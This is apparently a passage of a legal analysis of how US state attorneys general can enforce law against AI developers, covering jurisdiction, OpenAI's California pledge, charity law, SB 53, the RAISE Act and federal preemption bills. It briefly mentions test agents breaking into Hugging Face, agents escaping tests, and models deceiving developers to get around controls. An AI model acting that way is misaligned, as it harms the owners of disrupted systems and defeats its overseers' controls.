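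Some states can go further. Pennsylvania treats a company that registers to do business there as having agreed to be sued there over anything. Robert Mallory, a railway mechanic who lived in Virginia, used that law to sue Norfolk Southern, a Virginia company, in Pennsylvania over cancer he blamed on work in Ohio and Virginia. The US Supreme Court upheld the law five to four in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023). Justice Samuel Alito, whose vote decided the case, suggested that such laws might still unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. Few states have a similar statute, but any state could pass one, and a large employer can't easily avoid registering.

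Moving its headquarters would therefore help OpenAI little in the nine consumer protection suits over ChatGPT, since none of the states suing is its home. A move would matter more in a case about testing. If OpenAI had already moved its headquarters and laboratories to Texas when its agents broke into Hugging Face, California could still sue over assurances that OpenAI had given Californian customers. But to claim that the tests themselves were a nuisance, California would need some other local connection, such as Californians whose systems the agents disrupted. OpenAI could reply that it never aimed the agents at California.

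Moving now probably wouldn't help OpenAI escape Bonta's lawsuit over its tests, because courts generally decide whether they have power over a defendant from the facts at the time the plaintiff filed the case.

### How far a state can control tests elsewhere

Even a court with power over a company can't apply its state's law to everything the company does. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long interpreted that grant as limiting state laws that interfere with trade between states.

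California voters tested how far a state can regulate out-of-state businesses when they banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa and North Carolina would have to rebuild their barns or lose about 13% of the national market. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms elsewhere. All the Supreme Court justices rejected a general rule against state laws with effects outside the state, and a narrower majority let the ban stand. The ban set conditions for products sold in California, and it applied to local farmers too.

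By the same reasoning, a state could bar the sale of an AI model unless its developer had tested it in a secure environment, even if the tests took place in Texas. The developer would have to comply or give up its customers in that state, and moving its laboratory elsewhere would not change that.

The Pork decision is a weaker precedent for a model that nobody sells, such as the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI ran such tests in Texas and no harm reached California, a California law against them would directly control conduct in another state. The decision left in place older cases that cast doubt on such laws. But a state has a strong interest in preventing break-ins to computers within its borders, wherever the attacker is.

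The Supreme Court has also limited the penalties a state can impose. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury had awarded $4 million in punitive damages to a man whose new car BMW had repainted without telling him. The jury apparently reached that figure by counting similar sales across the country. The Court said Alabama couldn't punish BMW in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. An AG who wants a penalty for each misleading statement should therefore count only statements made to people in that AG's state. That still leaves California with an enormous number of potential violations, far more than Montana.

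### OpenAI's promise to stay in California

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's restructuring. About $19 billion of investment was at risk. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*.

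Leaving California would have been a poor way for OpenAI to avoid Bonta's review. Jennings, Delaware's AG, would have continued hers. Bonta could have gone to court before the company moved, and a hasty departure would have given him an argument that the nonprofit's assets needed protection. OpenAI would also have had to persuade its researchers to move, and any who preferred San Francisco could have joined a competitor there.

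The threat may still have influenced the negotiations. When they ended that October, Bonta told Fortune in a statement that his achievements included "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". In the signed memorandum, OpenAI agreed to keep both the nonprofit's and the company's headquarters in California, but only "subject to the NFP [nonprofit] Board's ability to advance the mission" and to both boards' duties under Delaware law (California Attorney General's Office (2025)).

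If OpenAI decided to move, it could say that its mission required it, and might argue that California's lawsuits were slowing its safety work or that Texas had the electricity it needed. Bonta could answer that reading the promise this way would make it worthless. A judge would probably try to give the promise some effect, perhaps by requiring a genuine reason connected with the mission. Cost alone would be a weak reason for the nonprofit, whose directors must put the mission first. The company's directors can give more weight to shareholders' financial interests, except in safety decisions.

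The memorandum sets no fine for leaving, and a court would hesitate to order executives to keep working in San Francisco. It would also struggle to calculate damages, since the charity isn't harmed by lost payroll and tax revenue. Bonta's best protection is the 21 days' notice he must receive before the nonprofit approves a headquarters move.

OpenAI could comply with the memorandum's wording and still move much of its work out of California. The memorandum doesn't define a headquarters or set a minimum number of Californian employees, and its notice requirement doesn't mention laboratories or data centres. So OpenAI could run its riskiest tests in another state without telling Bonta in advance.

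The pledge is also an odd fit for an agreement about charity law. The memorandum's opening pages refer to thousands of jobs, more than $1 billion a year in benefits to California's economy, and state and local tax revenue. These are good reasons for a governor to want OpenAI to stay, but Bonta's task was to protect assets dedicated to all of humanity, which doesn't obviously require OpenAI to have an office in San Francisco. The better justification is that a nearby headquarters helps the attorney general supervise the charity.

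### Why charitable assets are harder to move

A charity that moves to another state must still use its property for its charitable purpose. If the OpenAI Foundation moved to Texas, it would still have to use its assets to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. Delaware's merger law also prevents a charitable corporation from merging into a business if the charity would lose its charitable status.

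The Foundation's main asset is its stake in the company. Under section 169 of Delaware's corporation law, courts there treat shares in a Delaware corporation as located in Delaware, wherever their owner is. Even if the Foundation moved every employee to Austin, a Delaware judge could still rule on who controls those shares.

California's authority depends more on what OpenAI does in the state, because the OpenAI Foundation is an out-of-state nonprofit. If the Foundation ended its work in California and moved all its assets elsewhere, Attorney General Rob Bonta would have less authority over its future decisions. He could still sue over earlier decisions, including the 2019 transfer of the nonprofit's assets.

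The petitioners who opposed the restructuring had argued that the internal affairs doctrine didn't stop Bonta from applying California law to a Delaware nonprofit. OpenAI mentioned that dispute only in a footnote in its May 2025 letter to his office. The memorandum applies Delaware law to directors' duties but relies on California's statute for Bonta's power to supervise.

In the memorandum, OpenAI made no equivalent promise to remain a Delaware corporation. The company would have to notify Bonta before removing the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but reincorporating in Texas under a charter that copied every protection might not trigger that clause. The protections would have to be copied carefully, because OpenAI based its rule against weighing profit in safety decisions on a particular section of Delaware law, and a Texas judge might read the same words differently. Jennings could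 also object that the company no longer met the conditions on which she had cleared the restructuring.

If the Foundation itself reincorporated, its new state's AG would gain authority over it. A charity can't easily escape supervision altogether, so the more realistic danger is that OpenAI would choose a state whose AG was less interested in AI safety.

### Withdrawing a product or leaving the country

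A company can reduce its exposure in one state by blocking users there from a product or one of its features. In January 2026, xAI blocked Grok from generating images of people in bikinis in places where such images were illegal, which cost much less than withdrawing Grok would have. Blocking reduces future violations, but California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the real effect of xAI's block was unclear, and users can hide their location with widely available software.

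The social network Bluesky withdrew from Mississippi in August 2025 because the state's new age-check law carried fines of up to $10,000 per user. A small company can manage without users in Mississippi, but an AI developer would find it far harder to give up California, which has about an eighth of the country's population and many of its software businesses. Withdrawal also doesn't prevent harm from agents that escape from a test, since they can damage computers in a state where the developer has no customers.

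Leaving the country would slow enforcement but not end it. States sued TikTok while the Chinese company ByteDance owned it, because TikTok had millions of American users. Against a company abroad, a state attorney general may have to send court papers through an international process and ask a foreign court to help obtain documents. Courts in most countries refuse to collect another government's penalties. The attorney general could still pursue the company's bank accounts and offices in the United States, and payments from its customers there.

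Leaving the United States would be a very expensive way to avoid a state lawsuit. A developer would have to give up its American market to escape state enforcement fully, and it would then face the laws of its new home. The European Union, for example, regulates the most capable models directly. Moving to a country with weaker rules might cut the company off from advanced chips, because the American government restricts their export to some places.

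### What Delaware and California stand to lose

Roughly 2 million companies operate under Delaware's corporate law. They pay the state around $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, more than a quarter of its general revenue. But Delaware caps the annual franchise tax at $250,000, even for the largest listed companies. If 100 of those companies left, the state would lose at most $25 million a year in that tax, or a little over 1% of its income from incorporations.

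Delaware could therefore bear the loss of OpenAI or Anthropic, but it worries that such a departure could persuade thousands of other companies to follow, or new ones to incorporate elsewhere. In July 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in several AI companies, announced that it was moving its main business from Delaware to Nevada and urged start-ups to consider doing the same. Dropbox and Roblox also moved to Nevada, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved to Texas. By the end of 2025 a few dozen listed companies had left Delaware or proposed to leave, while about two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies were still incorporated there.

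Delaware's legislature had already responded in March 2025, after reports that Meta was considering leaving, by passing a law that protects deals between a company and its controlling shareholder from lawsuits if independent directors or other shareholders approve them. It also narrowed the range of internal records that shareholders can demand. Sherman and Neely (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk's 2018 Equity Award*, point out that the Tesla reversal left unresolved several issues that had encouraged companies to leave.

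These changes helped directors and controlling shareholders but did not reduce the AG's power to supervise charities or to seek revocation of a charter. Companies were mostly leaving because of shareholder lawsuits, so there is little evidence that an AG who enforced the law against an AI developer would drive many others away. Delaware's officials might still be cautious. When Jennings announced her agreement with OpenAI, Governor Matt Meyer began his statement by celebrating the company for "calling Delaware its corporate home" (Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025)).

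OpenAI created its new PBC in Delaware that same month, and Anthropic was still a Delaware corporation when it filed to go public a year later. California has more to lose than Delaware if a single company leaves, because AI developers employ thousands of highly paid people in California. That gives OpenAI more bargaining power with Bonta than with Jennings, but Bonta still sued the company barely a year after securing its promise to stay in the state.

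### AI money in Delaware's attorney general race

Companies can also try to influence who enforces the law against them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and prominent industry figures gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Most of the attention went to Congress, but some money linked to AI reached the race for Delaware attorney general.

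In August 2026 the Statehouse Fund began a $500,000 advertising campaign for Jennings, the incumbent. The group had received $525,000 from Public First Action, a national organisation to which Anthropic reported giving $40 million since February (Baker 2026, *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*). The advertisements praised her lawsuits against the Trump administration and apparently didn't mention AI. They cost slightly more than the roughly $475,000 that Jennings's own campaign had spent or held that year. Dwayne Bensing, a civil rights lawyer who challenged her for the Democratic nomination, had spent or held about $125,000.

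Bensing accused Jennings of "cozying up" to companies she should regulate. Jennings's campaign manager called the Statehouse Fund a pro-regulation group and said it probably liked her support for "guardrails around AI". Anthropic said its donations paid for education and policy work and could not be used to influence an election. Even with that restriction, a group that can pay for its education work with Anthropic's money has more of its other money left for campaigns.

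Michael Houghton, a Wilmington lawyer and the main funder of a second group backing Jennings, had done limited legal work for OpenAI. He told Baker that he had no part in OpenAI's restructuring talks with Jennings and that the company had given his group nothing. He said he had been friends with Jennings for more than 25 years.

Jennings won the primary easily (Bouthier 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*). She kept her office in November, when Democrats held every statewide post (Byrne 2026, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*). She was a two-term incumbent backed by the party leadership, so she might well have won without the advertisements.

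The day before the general election, Baker reported that Jennings's department had subpoenaed OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Nothing public suggests that the spending influenced that decision. The Hugging Face attack was an obvious reason to investigate, and California had done the same. But Anthropic is also a Delaware corporation, and if Jennings ever has to decide whether to investigate it, a group funded by one of its largest beneficiaries will already have spent half a million dollars on her re-election.

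## The federal attempt to displace state AI law

An AI company that moves to another state still has to deal with attorneys general (AGs) wherever it has customers. Congress could free the company from many state laws at once, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. Technology companies and the Trump administration have sought that protection since 2025. By early December 2026 Congress had not granted it, and a sponsor of the main House bill was rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would stay in force.

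### How preemption works

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. The resulting displacement of state law, called preemption, can happen with or without an explicit instruction from Congress.

*Express preemption* occurs when Congress explicitly bars states, in a statute, from regulating something. Its reach depends on the statute's wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked injured patients' lawsuits, because a damages award can force a manufacturer to change its product.

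*Conflict preemption* applies when a company can't obey both federal and state law, or when the state law would frustrate Congress's goals. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Supreme Court threw out a claim that Honda should have installed an airbag, even though the federal statute preserved claims under common law (judge-made law).

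*Field preemption* applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states. Nuclear safety is a standard example, but even there states kept some power. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California halt new nuclear plants for economic reasons. The next year it held that federal law did not bar a jury from awarding punitive damages against Kerr-McGee for contaminating a worker, Karen Silkwood, with plutonium. Federal regulation of AI is far less thorough, so a developer would struggle to argue that it leaves no room for state law.

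An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, because it is not a statute. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules to comply with an international court's judgment. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only if Congress has given them the authority. A president can still tell federal lawyers to sue states and tell agencies to withhold grants.

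### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The state laws most at stake are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Their main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
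|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
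| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can seek penalties for breaking these duties | The AG | The AG |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. A developer must also report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

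No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, prepared for the RAISE Act by creating a unit that will enforce state AI laws and investigate potential harms (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

### What a published safety plan lets a state prove

A company can normally protect itself from deception claims by promising less. SB 53 makes that harder for large developers by requiring them to publish a safety framework. If a developer promises in its framework to run a particular test before release and then skips it, California's attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that the model hurt anyone or that a customer read the promise.

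In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 in this way when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Such a dispute would be hard for an AG to win. SB 53 lets developers write most of their own commitments, so a company can also choose language that commits it to very little.

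Other states can use the same documents under their consumer protection statutes. Zweifel-Keegan describes how eight states, in the October suits over ChatGPT, contrasted OpenAI's public safety claims with the way it tested its products. An attorney general in a state without a frontier law could similarly cite a framework that California required OpenAI to publish. OpenAI could answer that few customers read the framework, and that a document the law forces it to publish is not advertising.

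### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models" or AI systems for ten years. Hung (2026) points out that the ban went well beyond laws that conflicted with federal policy. It would have blocked new and existing state laws, whatever their aims, and provided no federal oversight in their place. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans looked for another way to pass similar language that November. They considered adding it to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

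President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the part of a $42 billion federal broadband programme not needed for building networks.

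The funding threat could influence a governor who is deciding whether to sign a bill, but it does not stop an AG from enforcing a law already in effect. The threat is also open to legal challenge, because Congress can attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, but here the president added a condition about AI to money Congress had provided for broadband.

The task force has a hard job because there are few federal AI rules that a state law could conflict with. It can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on California's pork law weakened that argument. Free speech claims may be more promising, especially against laws that restrict what a model can produce. In August 2026, the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI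 in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban.

In a July 2026 proposal, the administration also criticised Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In November the Justice Department announced a task force on AI misuse. It will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which is separate from suing states over their laws (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

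### The companies' accord with the White House

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They promised strong internal controls on their models, an independent external auditor to check those controls, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the promises "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

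A voluntary accord does not displace state law, and it may help the states. If a company told the public that an outside auditor was checking its controls but never hired one, an AG could call that deceptive. Another federal arrangement, a voluntary framework for testing new models, is less useful to AGs. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September.

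### The bills before Congress

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under its proposal, states could enforce general laws against fraud and harm to consumers or children, but they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

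Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft with a similar division on June 4. Their Great American AI Act would have placed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have regulated how people use and sell AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have created federal requirements for frontier models, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared with those state laws.

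Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, called the draft "an incredibly broad preemption regime", quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, also objected, calling federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

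Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an annual independent audit and report critical safety incidents. The largest would also need continuous assessment by a federally licensed verifier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

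In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law as targets, although the word "new" might seem to exempt laws already in force. A court might have to decide whether the ban covers them.

State AGs who opted in would also receive incident reports and could seek up to $1 million per violation for each day it lasted. A violation lasting 30 days could cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a California court counted it as one violation. The summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident without requiring an injury, so the bill might have covered the Hugging Face attack.

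*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates criticized that wording, Anthropic called it "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, The Next Web reported.

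### Which powers each proposal would remove

| Proposal | AI-specific statutes | Consumer protection and public nuisance | Charity oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Unenforceable for ten years, with some exceptions | Disputed | Probably unaffected |
| 2025 executive order | Still in force, but exposed to federal lawsuits and funding pressure | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Great American AI Act draft | No laws specifically on AI development for three years | Preserved | Preserved |
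| FRONTIER Act, July version | No new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Preserved if the law applies generally | Preserved |
| FRONTIER Act, November outline | More protective laws survive | Probably preserved | Probably preserved |

The moratorium's effect on general laws was uncertain because the House text spared some of them. According to a Senate Commerce Committee analysis, language of this kind would also block civil claims, since the Supreme Court has interpreted "regulating" to include product liability and other common-law claims.

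A federal ban on state laws "relating to" AI could block the suits over ChatGPT because of that phrase. Congress had used the same words to bar states from enforcing laws "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. When AGs tried to use their general consumer protection statutes against misleading fare advertisements, the Supreme Court held in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that federal law preempted this use of the statutes.

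Even a clause preserving general laws would not protect every state case, as Honda's victory shows. If a federally licensed verifier had accepted OpenAI's precautions for testing dangerous models and California then asked a judge to order stricter ones, OpenAI could argue that the order would frustrate the federal scheme. OpenAI would have a weaker argument against a penalty for lying about its tests, because Congress would have no evident reason to protect such lies.

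None of these proposals is aimed at charity law. An AG who enforces OpenAI's 2025 commitments is exercising a general power to supervise how nonprofits use their assets, whether or not they are AI companies.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

A company can also challenge a state law without help from Congress by arguing that it violates the Constitution. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta three days before the law took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and also argued that it violated the company's freedom of speech.

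In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, as reported in Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI wanted him to apply strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. California argued for the easier test for commercial speech. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI came closest to succeeding on its free speech claim. Bernal decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, so the law's constitutionality remains open, as Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* notes.

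xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Bonta told the court that the summaries help consumers choose between models and are therefore "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about these systems (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). The judges heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

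The same appeals court recently let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reporting of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). Summarising training data seems closer to reporting a company's own emissions, since the developer knows what data it used. SB 53's risk assessments involve more prediction and judgement, so they may be more vulnerable to a free speech challenge.

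Congress could give xAI the relief from AB 2013 that the courts have so far refused. The June draft would have suspended the law, according to Trahan's office. The July bill probably would not, because the list of data sources that AB 2013 requires is not a disclosure about catastrophic risk.

### One national standard or many state laws

Supporters of preemption argue that developers can't comply efficiently with fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It estimated that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions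 about adoption and productivity.

The cost argument is weaker for the most capable models. Most of those 131 laws have little to do with catastrophic risk, and only three states have comparable frontier statutes. A developer can write one framework that satisfies all three, although their reporting deadlines differ. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own.

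National security is a better reason for federal control. An AG's office has no access to classified intelligence about foreign hackers or weapons programmes, and a model released in one state is available in all of them. The federal government is also better placed to halt a dangerous release quickly. But these are reasons to create federal powers, which Congress could do without removing the states' own.

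States can reply that they acted while Congress did not. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made earlier congressional proposals "obsolete" and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball. State laws also let legislators see which duties work before Congress imposes them nationally, and the FRONTIER Act's framework and incident reports closely resemble SB 53's. In September 2026 a bipartisan coalition of 26 AGs also urged Congress to create a comprehensive federal framework immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

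### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that uses "floor preemption". Developers everywhere would have to meet the federal standard, and states could demand more. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not yet released the full text. Its wording will matter because a state rule can be stricter in one respect and looser in another. New York's 72-hour deadline, for example, might be more protective than a federal deadline even if New York required developers to report fewer incidents.

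A federal floor would give the states most of what they want, but companies might have little reason to support it because it would leave much of the variation among state laws that they complain about. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Until Congress and the president agree, the administration can keep challenging state laws in court, and state AGs can keep enforcing the ones that survive.
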